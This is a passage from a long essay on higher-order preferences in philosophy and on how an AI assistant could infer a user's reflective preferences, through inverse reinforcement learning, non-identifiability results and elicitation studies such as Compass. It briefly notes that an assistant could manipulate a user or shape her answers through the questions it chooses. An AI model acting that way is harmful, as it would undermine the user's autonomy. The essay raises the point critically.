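Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raises this problem for Frankfurt by asking whether someone could be a wanton about her own second-order volitions, having several without caring which one prevails. Frankfurt's definitions allow this. Second-order volitions are "simply desires", so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A third-order volition might favor one of the second-order ones, but the person may not care about that volition either, and the same question arises at every higher level.

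Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a decisive commitment to one first-order desire leaves no further question open. Watson replies that such a commitment is arbitrary if it is just a refusal to go to a higher order. If it is something more, then the commitment, not the hierarchy of desires, gives the desire its special standing. People can commit themselves to a course of action without forming a desire about a desire.

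Watson's own account distinguishes desires that come from a person's judgment of what is worth doing from those, such as hunger and anger, that arise whatever she judges. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing even slight value in hurting him. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. A person usually asks first which action is most worth doing, and any second-order volition follows from her answer and gets its authority from it.

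If Watson is right, "I want to be someone who saves" matters only if it means that Dana thinks saving the money is more worthwhile than having the coat. But her judgment may be unreliable at midnight. Watson notes that some desires make their object seem worthwhile only while the desire lasts. By contrast, a person can believe even after dinner that eating when hungry is worthwhile. Dana's desire may have distorted her judgment in this way if she thinks a good coat is worth buying only while she is looking at coats, but not if she still thinks so at breakfast. The earlier objection about Joe at the mirror applies to her judgment at breakfast too, however.

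In 1987 Watson conceded that his earlier account had overlooked people who fully embrace a course of action without judging it best, perhaps because it is fun. Dana may agree that saving would be better and still fully embrace buying the coat, without feeling overpowered.

### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt spent much of his later work trying to say what it is to side with a desire, and *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces the main steps. In an essay published in 1988, Frankfurt compared siding with a desire to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once the results agree and there is no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person can stop questioning a desire when she finds no conflict in her answers and expects none. Her decision makes the desire fully her own. If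 a rival desire persists, the conflict is then between that desire and her.

A weakness of the comparison is that Dana's checks on her desire for the coat might all agree because she was in the same mood each time, whereas independent checks of a sum tend to find its right answer.

Frankfurt called a person wholehearted when she has no conflict of this kind at any level. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that the desires such a person rejects give her no reason to act on them. He thinks that wanting something only raises the question of whether to accept the desire as one's own, while some philosophers hold that it always gives a person at least a weak reason to pursue it. He imagines having a sudden urge to kill the son he loves. The urge is real, but it gives him no reason to kill him, not even one that his love outweighs.

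A decision is itself something a person does, so one can ask whether she endorses it. In 1992 Frankfurt turned to "satisfaction", a state of the whole mind in which it has no tendency to change its condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes it as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Satisfaction requires no further belief, attitude or decision, so the regress stops because there is nothing more to endorse.

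Peeters accepts that this stops the regress but thinks it sacrifices too much. As David Velleman pointed out, a depressed person may also feel no resistance to her desires. Frankfurt said the absence of resistance has to be reflective, which would separate the satisfied person from the wanton. Peeters asks how it could be reflective when satisfaction doesn't require the person to do anything. Velleman also doubted that disowning a desire is good for people. Freud's patient the Rat Man both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought the Rat Man became ill from trying to cut himself off from his hatred, and that Frankfurt recommends the same effort to anyone who is divided. Frankfurt answered that identification, unlike repression, does not hide a desire from consciousness.

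Frankfurt's replies explain why a higher-order preference has authority in someone who is undivided about it, such as a smoker with no doubts about quitting. But Dana may be undecided about saving itself, in which case she isn't satisfied with either side of the conflict. *It's Easy Being Free* also points out that a person whose desires conflict across orders can revise the second-order volition to fit the first-order desire, and that this may be the more rational choice. Dana might decide that she has been too hard on herself about clothes. An assistant that assumes she should give up the coat makes that choice for her.

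### When the lower order seems right

The best-known case against following one's considered judgment comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) describes the episode and two influential readings of it. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck accepts the morality of the slave-owning society he grew up in, and his conscience torments him for helping Jim escape. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two armed slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. Afterwards he believes he did wrong out of weakness.

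Jonathan Bennett read this as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She argues that throughout the journey Huck has been taking in evidence, without ever deliberating about it, that Jim is a person just like him, and that this is largely why he can't hand Jim over. He acts for a good reason that his considered judgment leaves out. Philosophers call this inverse akrasia. As in ordinary akrasia, the person acts against their own better judgment, but here the judgment is mistaken and they do the right thing for the right reasons.

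Huck wants to do right as he understands it, and he is ashamed that his feelings stopped him from turning Jim in. An assistant that served this higher-order preference would have helped him betray Jim.

Clarke thinks both readings are too kind to Huck. Near the end of the novel, Jim is a prisoner in a cabin. Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but they drag out the rescue for three weeks as a game. They fill the cabin with rats and snakes, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck shows no concern. Even on the raft, when Jim talks of getting his children out of slavery, Huck sympathises with the man who owns them. Clarke concludes that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome wrongful assumptions. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* (2020) describes the opposite of Huck's case, in which someone does wrong by following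 a mistaken judgment. It uses such cases to argue against theories that hold people responsible only for conduct that expresses their true values and cares, whether or not they endorse them.

Clarke's evidence counts against trusting feelings in general, but it doesn't show that the higher-order preference should always prevail. When Huck faces the slave hunters, his judgment is worse than his impulse. But his case is an imperfect guide to Dana's. Betraying Jim would be wrong because of what would happen to Jim, so an assistant should refuse to help with it regardless of Huck's first-order or higher-order preferences.

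In another of Arpaly's cases, this one without a victim, Emily has always judged that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy. The research makes little use of her talents, and the students who thrive are very unlike her. She notices these things but doesn't count them when she deliberates, and she finally quits against her own best judgment. Arpaly thinks Emily acts rationally in quitting, because her unhappiness was a response to reasons she had left out of her deliberation. An assistant that treated her judgment about the doctorate as the standard, and her reluctance as a failing, would have helped keep her in a program that didn't suit her.

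A higher-order preference can also come from being taught shame. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and compares him with a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life. The celibate accepts the loss of something he sees some good in, while the first man doesn't think he would lose anything. Suppose the first man wants to be rid of the desire altogether, and acting on it would harm no one. His wish is a clear higher-order preference, but it is doubtful that an assistant would do him any good by helping him suppress the desire. Watson's account doesn't explain this doubt, because the man sincerely judges the desire to be worthless.

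Watson's account does better when a feeling outlasts the judgment behind it. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still feel guilty at the idea of it even when she no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson counts this aversion as a product of her upbringing, no more a judgment of value than hunger is. But she might use the same words as someone who does think divorce wicked, so an assistant couldn't tell the two people apart by what they said.

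### Wanting, and thinking that one ought to want

The LessWrong post about Stanovich left open how to tell a smoker's real wish not to want cigarettes from a mere belief that it is good to think smoking is bad. One reader suggested asking whether smoking actually is bad, since nobody can judge a reflective preference without looking at the world. Another replied that this was only a start, because what counts as "actually bad" depends on values. The first reader's question tests whether the smoker's wish would be well founded, but not whether he has it, since he could know that smoking is bad for him and still be content to go on wanting cigarettes.

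How the wish affects his life is better evidence. Watson says that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would count against her holding it. Frankfurt adds that a person who cares about something, rather than merely wanting it, wants to go on wanting it and takes steps to revive the desire if it fades. Someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. If Dana cares about saving, she will be uneasy when she realises she hasn't thought about it for a month. If she only believes that responsible adults save, she may feel embarrassed when someone brings it up but otherwise forget about it.

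Asking about a preference may help create it. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She realizes she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. Brown accepts that the conversation partly constructed this desire, and cites psychologists who argue that people form some preferences only when someone elicits them. Dana might likewise have made her remark about saving because it seemed the proper thing to say, and might come to want to save later. Until she does, an assistant that holds her to the remark is enforcing a common idea of what responsible adults do.

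### People who change

Higher-order preferences also change over a lifetime, sometimes because of the choice they are supposed to guide. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as having a first child. A person can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about most. She may hope never to become someone who puts children before work, then become that person and be glad of it. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. That desire is a higher-order preference because it concerns how her later preferences will form, but it doesn't determine which later preferences would be better.

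Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to weigh the different selves in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person scores each outcome by a weighted average of the values that she places on it at different times. Suppose someone offers Dana a well-paid job that would make her care more about money and less about free time. At present she values taking the job at 2 and staying where she is at 6. If she took the job, she would come to value having it at 9. If she stayed, she would go on valuing that at 6. Giving her present self a weight of *w* and her later self the rest, the job scores

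2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*,

and staying scores 6. The job therefore wins only if *w* is below 3/7, or about 43%. The calculation assumes that a 6 means the same to both selves, which is hard to establish. It also leaves open how Dana should set *w*. That is a question about how much each set of her preferences should count, so her answer to it is another higher-order preference, and taking the job might change that one too.

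Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love music that doesn't yet move her. She knows she has only a dim idea of what is good about it, so Callard doesn't think her present standard can fully justify the effort. Only the person she is trying to become could properly explain why the music was worth learning to love. An assistant that switched to something catchier whenever she got bored would defeat her purpose. But it would also be wrong to treat her present idea of a music lover as settled, since she is taking the class to improve on it. Dana may be in this position with thrift. She may think that a saver buys nothing, whereas someone who handles money well might own one warm coat.

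### Reflection with more than one ending

Perhaps these disagreements would disappear if Dana reflected for long enough. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. The wish to be a certain kind of person is a higher-order preference. Yudkowsky's proposal was for all of humanity, but an assistant could try something similar for one user.

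In "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is one correct way to extrapolate a person's values. If the outcome of reflection determines what a person's values are, there is no independent fact by which to judge that the reflection went wrong. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may consider it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her something. Carlsmith asks what could make one of these views correct.

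The order in which a person learns things can also affect their higher-order preferences. Suppose Dana reads a book about retiring early and adopts its plan. She then reads a memoir by someone who put off every pleasure and fell ill at fifty, and takes it as advice to buy insurance. If she had read the memoir first, it might have convinced her not to put things off, and she might then have thought a frightened man wrote the retirement book. She learns the same facts in either order but ends up with different higher-order preferences about saving, and she could explain what was wrong with the alternative in either case.

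Carlsmith sees several problems with using a person's actual attitudes to decide how that person ought to reflect. Dana may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about the coat. If her views on reflection are mistaken, nothing is left to correct them. It is also unclear why those views should outrank everything else she cares about. This last objection is close to Watson's argument. If someone wants a co-worker to suffer and also wants not to want this, both are just desires. Using the attitudes Dana would have after reflecting is no better, because almost any process, including brainwashing, can leave a person approving of it.

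Carlsmith thinks many ways of reflecting may agree on some points, so he doesn't conclude that anything goes. For example, he thinks it unlikely that many of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. He suggests treating wiser versions of oneself as advisers whose advice one is free to reject. He also agreed with a reader who suggested idealising in small steps, with the person at each step endorsing the next. This would suit an assistant, which could ask what Dana would want if she knew one more fact or had slept on the question. Dana could find out by learning the fact or sleeping on it.

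### When a higher-order preference has a good claim

The philosopher Michael Bratman answers Watson by appealing to what higher-order preferences do. Some are policies about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding how to act. These policies hold a person's plans together over months and years, and Bratman thinks this is why they speak for her. If Dana reliably treats saving as a reason, she can sign a lease or promise to help her sister next year. A whim about what to want is also a higher-order preference, but it doesn't hold her plans together.

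This makes stability the first condition. Dana's wish to save should be present at midnight as well as at breakfast, and should have lasted more than a week. A stable policy avoids Watson's charge of arbitrariness because it has a role in her life that just another desire lacks. Stability also excludes judgments that last only as long as a craving. But it doesn't exclude the convictions of Huck or the man who fears the devil, since they may hold them for life.

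Their cases call for a second condition, independence from pressure. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a hypothetical person whose higher-order desires were implanted with a microchip or by hypnosis. Frankfurt holds that what matters is the person's current effort to define and manage herself, not the history of her attitudes. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes his view as "structural" and contrasts it with "procedural" views such as Gerald Dworkin's and John Christman's, in which it matters how the person came to endorse the desire. An assistant has good reason to prefer the procedural view, because a skilled manipulator, or the assistant itself, could produce a user who was entirely satisfied with her desires.

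Independence doesn't require Dana to have invented her values. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, autonomy requires only the capacity to assess one's desires and values critically. Dana's parents could encourage her to save without damaging that capacity, but shame may well have damaged it in a man who is too frightened to ask whether his desire does any harm.

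The third condition is that the preference would survive relevant information, including information about its origin and effects. Emily's conviction about her doctorate might not survive a list of the things she had already noticed. Huck's might not survive if he put into words what he knew about Jim, though Clarke's reading leaves room for doubt. The man who fears the devil might change his mind if he learned that his desire harms nobody, but not if he rejected the evidence, as Grill's Jehovah's Witness would. The order in which someone learns the facts can matter, so the preference should survive them in any order. If it doesn't, the assistant can't claim to know what Dana would want on reflection. This condition can't be tested in Paul's cases, because the relevant information comes only with the experience.

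Both first-order and higher-order preferences can meet these conditions. Dana's general wish that her choices rest on true beliefs probably meets all three, while she will drop her preference for the expensive fund once she learns the fee, so the higher-order preference should prevail. Her wish to save may also meet the conditions, but so may her love of good clothes, if she has had it since school, nobody pushed her into it and she knows what it costs. She would then have two well-founded preferences, and it would be false to say that her will favors saving over clothes.

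She could tell the assistant in advance which of the two should govern orders placed after eleven at night. This instruction would express a second-order volition in Frankfurt's full sense. The assistant would have more reason to follow it than her general wish to be someone who saves, because she would have formed it with this conflict in mind.

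## How an AI could learn a user's higher-order preferences

Few users will give an assistant a standing instruction about orders placed after eleven at night. Without one, the assistant has to infer what a user endorses from what she does, what she says when asked, or how she answers repeated questions over weeks. Each method depends on an assumption about how the evidence relates to her preferences. If that assumption is wrong, the assistant can draw a wrong conclusion from accurate observations.

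### Inferring preferences from choices

The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that earn the most reward. The inverse method starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it, usually assuming that people choose what they prefer apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model without that assumption, because many human errors are systematic. If a man smokes every day but wishes he could quit, a program that allows only for random slips could predict his smoking very well and still infer that he values smoking above quitting.

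The agents in the model can have false beliefs, and they discount the future hyperbolically. A reward worth *U* that arrives after a delay *d* has a present value of

*U* / (1 + *kd*),

where *k* sets how steeply the agent discounts. If *k* is 1 and the delay is in days, 100 dollars today beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which has a present value of only 55. Seen from today, though, 110 dollars in 31 days (3.44) beats 100 dollars in 30 days (3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, the agent switches and takes the 100 dollars.

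In the main example, Alice sets out for lunch at a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Suppose the donuts are worth 10 to her and the cafe meal 24, *k* is 1, and the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe five. At the start, the cafe meal has a present value of 24/6 = 4 and the donuts 10/4 = 2.5, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth the full 10 and the cafe meal, still two steps away, is worth 24/3 = 8, so she eats the donuts.

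Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee that she will switch. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated", meaning she predicts her own choices correctly, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If that route is seven steps long, the cafe meal has a present value of 24/8 = 3, which is better than the donuts she knows she would eat on the shorter route.

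To learn preferences, the program runs the model in reverse. It considers a large set of possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, type, discount rate and tendency to choose at random. It works out how probable the observed route would be for each of them, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | choices) ∝ P(choices | agent) × P(agent).

In one test, the agent went to the donut shop in two episodes out of three and took the long way round to the cafe in the other. The program estimated a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. Someone who prefers the cafe might still give in when donuts are close, but someone who prefers donuts would have little reason to take the detour. A version of the program without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

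The program can also infer false beliefs. If a man walks towards a closed noodle shop before going to a cafe, he may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. His lunch at the cafe would then be poor evidence that he likes the cafe best.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of people who saw the same routes. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe. With a margin of error of seven points, this is compatible with an even split, and the program's 0.59 is also close to even. The example shows that an agent's most frequent choice need not be the best guess at its preference, but not how often such a program would guess right about real people.

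The model also takes an agent's real preferences to be its undiscounted utilities, which are not higher-order preferences. Alice, like Frankfurt's wanton, may not care which of her desires moves her. Beth's detour is better evidence of a higher-order preference, because she accepts a longer walk to keep herself from acting on one of her desires. Similarly, if Dana deleted a shop's app every evening and reinstalled it every morning, an assistant would have some reason to think she didn't want to shop at night. Even this isn't conclusive, since her desire to save money might just be stronger in the early evening.

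Someone new to a task may also choose badly because she is still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model an observer who tries to infer a person's goal by watching her improve. They prove that some methods succeed under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other settings.

### Two explanations for the same choices

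All of these programs are limited in what they can learn. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards were.

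Less contrived planners cause the same trouble. Suppose that Dana, when she can either buy a coat or save the money, always buys at midnight and always saves at breakfast. Two explanations fit:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the coat | 4 | 6 |
| Value of saving | 6 | 4 |
| Bias | Temptation adds 3 to the coat at midnight | Worry adds 3 to saving at breakfast |
| Midnight | Coat 7, saving 6: she buys | Coat 6, saving 4: she buys |
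| Breakfast | Coat 4, saving 6: she saves | Coat 6, saving 7: she saves |

Observing more of Dana's choices, at night or in the morning, would not favour either explanation, because both predict every choice. But an assistant that accepted the first would try at midnight to talk Dana out of buying the coat, while one that accepted the second would tell her at breakfast to stop worrying and buy it.

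Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, would make things worse because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Dana might be perfectly rational and value exactly what she does, coats at midnight and savings at breakfast. She might be perfectly anti-rational and always do what she values least. Or she might value nothing and behave this way regardless. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas a realistic one has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Reversing both the values and the planner in any realistic explanation also gives another of about the same complexity that predicts the same behaviour. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem because it depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language and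 gives only informal reasons for thinking that realistic explanations are complex.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares the problem to a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist can ignore the difference because both theories make the same predictions. But the difference matters when an AI system acts on people's preferences, because explanations that predict the same behaviour may lead it to take very different actions. A reader of the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. One explanation is that he would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. Another is that he really wants heroin, as his behaviour would show if he tried it, and is making a mistake by abstaining.

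Economists face a similar problem even with people who reason perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, gives an example with two situations and two options. Describing a person's discount rate, rewards and beliefs takes eleven numbers, but the person's choices provide only two, so researchers have to make further assumptions. They can sometimes treat the rewards as known, which makes it easier to infer the beliefs. This would work well for Dana's fund. If the assistant assumes that she wants more money rather than less, her choice of the more expensive of two funds with the same shares suggests that she is wrong about the fee. The assistant can't make an equally safe assumption about the coat.

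Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative" because observation alone can't justify them. The donut model works only because it includes some. For example, it excludes anti-rational agents, and it treats the pull of nearby donuts as a bias, though it could also be modeled as a preference for eating soon. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

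### Letting the person decide what counts as a bias

Armstrong suggests taking the missing assumptions from the person. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he models what a person wants as

reward function = revealed preferences + bias term.

The bias term corrects the revealed preferences. The person's higher-order preferences determine it entirely, so something counts as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one. Suppose Dana's behaviour at midnight implies a value of 7 for the coat and 6 for saving. If she regards the temptation as a bias, the bias term subtracts 3 from the coat's value, and saving ranks higher. If she doesn't, the bias term is zero and the coat still ranks higher.

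According to Armstrong, people can disown parts of their decisions in two ways. They may wish that a factor such as prejudice or worry did not influence them. They may also want their decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency over time. Preferences of a still higher order can make exceptions to these wishes. In a well-known story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then hears that there is also cherry and switches to blueberry. Most people would not want an option they reject to affect their choice in this way. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy also lets an option he rejects affect his choice, and he would probably endorse doing so.

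Armstrong assumes that higher-order preferences always take precedence, because he isn't sure how else to weigh the levels against each other. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies to this assumption. An assistant could adopt the rule about biases without the assumption and count only stable, informed endorsements.

The rule lets the AI choose between the two explanations of Dana's behaviour if she disowns either the temptation or the worry, but not if she disowns both or neither. The rule is a normative assumption, but anyone who wants AI to serve higher-order preferences has already made it. The remaining difficulty is learning what she endorses. Armstrong would have the AI use data it couldn't have influenced, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. He suggests working out which higher-order preferences the person would have endorsed that year if asked, but acknowledges that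 the AI could influence the result by choosing which questions to ask.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to what people say, since speaking is a kind of behaviour. "I regret buying coats" may express regret, politeness or a wish to sound sensible. An assistant that takes Dana's words as evidence of what she endorses assumes that she is sincere and knows her own preferences.

### Asking

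The wording of a question can change the answer. In a survey experiment by Rugg, which CBS News describes, 75% of Americans would "not allow" speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) attributes differences between countries in a wording effect to cultural values, which suggests that no single correction would work for every user. Dana might well agree that an assistant should "remind" her of her savings goal at midnight but object to it "questioning" her purchases, even if it would send the same message in either case.

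As with Brown's lawyer, asking about a preference can also help to create it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, bases this view partly on the finding that methods of asking that ought to be equivalent produce different orderings. For instance, many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second.

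People may even defend a preference they never expressed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a paper on the human judgments used to train AI systems, cites experiments in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces and then secretly swapped their choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made. So if an assistant records Dana's view wrongly and later shows her the record, her agreement may be weak evidence that the record is right.

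A user may also need help constructing a preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, point out that a shopper can't state a preference about a fabric she has never heard of. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer at once, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation, and all of them wanted help with at least one feature. Examples led to an answer in 85% of cases and explanations in 75%. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so it can't show how many answers would have lasted.

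Saracay and colleagues also tested five AI models on simulated shoppers who become aware of their preferences only when the assistant asks, shows or explains the right thing. None of the models led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it had all the preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out over five turns. Each simulated shopper has a target item that fixes her preferences in advance, so the test measures how well an assistant uncovers preferences that already exist. If Dana has never formed a view on whether thrift should govern her late shopping, she has no existing preference on that question for an assistant to uncover.

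A larger experiment suggests that good questions help people say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post that would help or harm it. The other half received similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. In the interview group, 48% preferred the new feed to the one based on their first description, 29% preferred the old one and 23% were neutral. People who revised alone were almost evenly split, so having a second attempt doesn't explain the improvement. The question about purpose comes closest to eliciting a higher-order preference, because a person has to say what she wants her reading to do for her before she says what she likes to read.

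An assistant that helps construct a preference also needs to know how much influence the user will accept. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that an AI should estimate what would improve a person's well-being and act on that estimate only in ways her higher-order preferences permit. These preferences might limit how far the AI may change her beliefs, or whether it may influence what she comes to care about. They restrict how the AI acts on its estimate, whereas Armstrong uses higher-order preferences to correct the estimate of what a person wants. The assistant still has to learn these restrictions, and its questions about them can also influence the user's answers.

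### Compass: prompts during everyday use

A single interview soon goes out of date, and asking about every item would exhaust users. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, add that answers about particular posts are hard to generalise. Their 20 young participants wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The study can't show how common this gap is, because it selected people who had one.

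Compass (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension that asks people brief questions as they browse YouTube Shorts, an endless feed of short videos. It aims to serve reflective preferences, the ones a person holds after considering her goals and values. A user writes a preference such as "scientific fun facts" and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". Compass expands this into a list of relevant kinds of video, then uses her answers to questions in the feed to refine the list. For instance, if it is unclear whether a video about human culture counts as a scientific fun fact, Compass asks her.

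Compass also looks for preferences that the user hasn't stated. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest an "Avoid" preference for video games. Every so often it summarises what she has been watching and how her preferences have changed the feed.

Compass then acts on the answers. When fewer than 6% of videos over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for, plays and likes matching videos in a background tab, so that YouTube recommends more of them. If that is too slow, it inserts matching videos into the feed. It removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them.

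In a ten-day field study, eight people used Compass and seven used a baseline version without the prompts or the continuous adjustment. Baseline users could write their preferences on a separate page and press a button to realign their feeds. The plan was for each person to complete up to five half-hour sessions.

| Average per participant | Compass | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos matching a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
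| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Refinements of a preference | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Background rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The seven baseline users made one refinement in total, while the eight Compass users made 92, including 73 in the feed itself. One baseline user forgot that the system existed. The difference in refinements is hard to attribute to chance, so the study gives good reason to think that people revise their stated preferences more often when prompted at a relevant moment.

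The evidence on wanted content is harder to interpret. The difference was 29 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval based on the spread of the results runs from about 10 to 48, so an improvement is likely but its size is very uncertain. The two versions also differed in more than the prompts. Compass ran far more simulated viewing and inserted 107 videos directly, which would have raised the share of matching videos even if it had learned nothing new about its users. Barua and colleagues attribute the better feeds largely to the simulated viewing. A study would have to give both groups the same automatic adjustment to isolate the effect of the prompts.

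There was no significant difference for "Avoid" preferences, which might match guilty pleasures more closely. Compass users felt significantly more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for purposeful scrolling and time well spent, but those differences could easily be chance in a group this small. The researchers recruited participants from a university population through personal connections, and ten days is too short to tell whether people would keep answering the prompts. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive.

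Most of the preferences people wrote were about topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants. Few were about how they used the feed, such as whether they watched compulsively. So Compass may have mostly learned more precise first-order preferences. Wanting more history videos is different from wanting to be someone who prefers history to gossip, and people are more likely to express the first kind of preference when asked about the video on the screen.

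### Asking again after the consequences

Later evidence might come from asking people again once they have seen how a decision turned out. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this for conversations with AI chatbots. It asks the user to rate a conversation about, say, travel or shopping. If an email on a similar topic arrives later, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows her the conversation again and asks whether she would change her rating.

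Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 of their 182 recorded conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Users changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of those 71 conversations, lowering it in 32. One woman had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy no longer applied. The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = .045), but it was the only one of five results that was, and with five tests and eight people it could be due to chance. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, so the study provides little evidence about purchases or other choices with lasting effects.

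The extension collects judgments of chatbot answers, but an assistant could use the same method to learn higher-order preferences. It could ask Dana how she feels about the coat when it arrives and again a month later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat the later rating as the correct one, and an assistant shouldn't either, as Joe's regret at the mirror shows. But if Dana gave the same answer at midnight, at breakfast and a month later, the assistant would have good evidence that her view was stable.

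### Data that may not exist

All these methods assume that the evidence exists. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that for some choices it doesn't, which is a problem even for an AI that draws the right conclusions from all available data. One such case is a choice between options that are "on a par", meaning that they offer different kinds of value and neither is better, but they aren't equally good. A person may settle such a choice by committing to one option, which gives her a new reason to prefer it. If she commits to tennis over football, she will choose tennis from then on, just as if she had always preferred it. An AI that sees only her choices will miss that her preference came from a commitment that was hers to make.

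Paul's transformative choices, such as becoming a parent, raise another problem. An AI might use other people's experience to predict how much the user would value being a parent, but different people's utilities have no common scale. The AI can't convert a parent's score of 7 to the user's scale unless it can match at least two points on her scale to two points on the user's. Ratings in words are easier to compare, though people may mean different things by "liked".

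Some bioethicists hope to avoid relying on other people's values by training a predictor on a patient's own emails and posts. Villiger replies that a program can't predict anything from personal data without a generalisation. It might find that someone watches many baby videos, but to conclude that he would value being a parent, it has to assume that people who watch more of them value parenthood more. That assumption is based on other people. The program could generalise from his own past instead, but his past contains no comparable choice. The prediction therefore rests either on other people's values or on his own values about something else.

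This objection is weaker against predicting how Dana will feel about a coat, since she has bought coats before and the assistant can ask how she felt about them. A prediction based on similar people can also be useful evidence if the assistant presents it as such. But Dana may never have decided how much thrift should count against good clothes, in which case no record of her behaviour contains the answer.

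Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag a possible case of parity when the values at stake differ in kind, neither outweighs the other, and several explanations fit the data equally well. Dana's decision about the coat may well meet these conditions, since thrift and good clothes are different kinds of value and two opposite explanations fit everything she has bought. If she also says, both at midnight and at breakfast, that neither matters more to her, the assistant has reason to stop inferring which she prefers and leave the decision to her.

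## Detecting a conflict and putting it to the user

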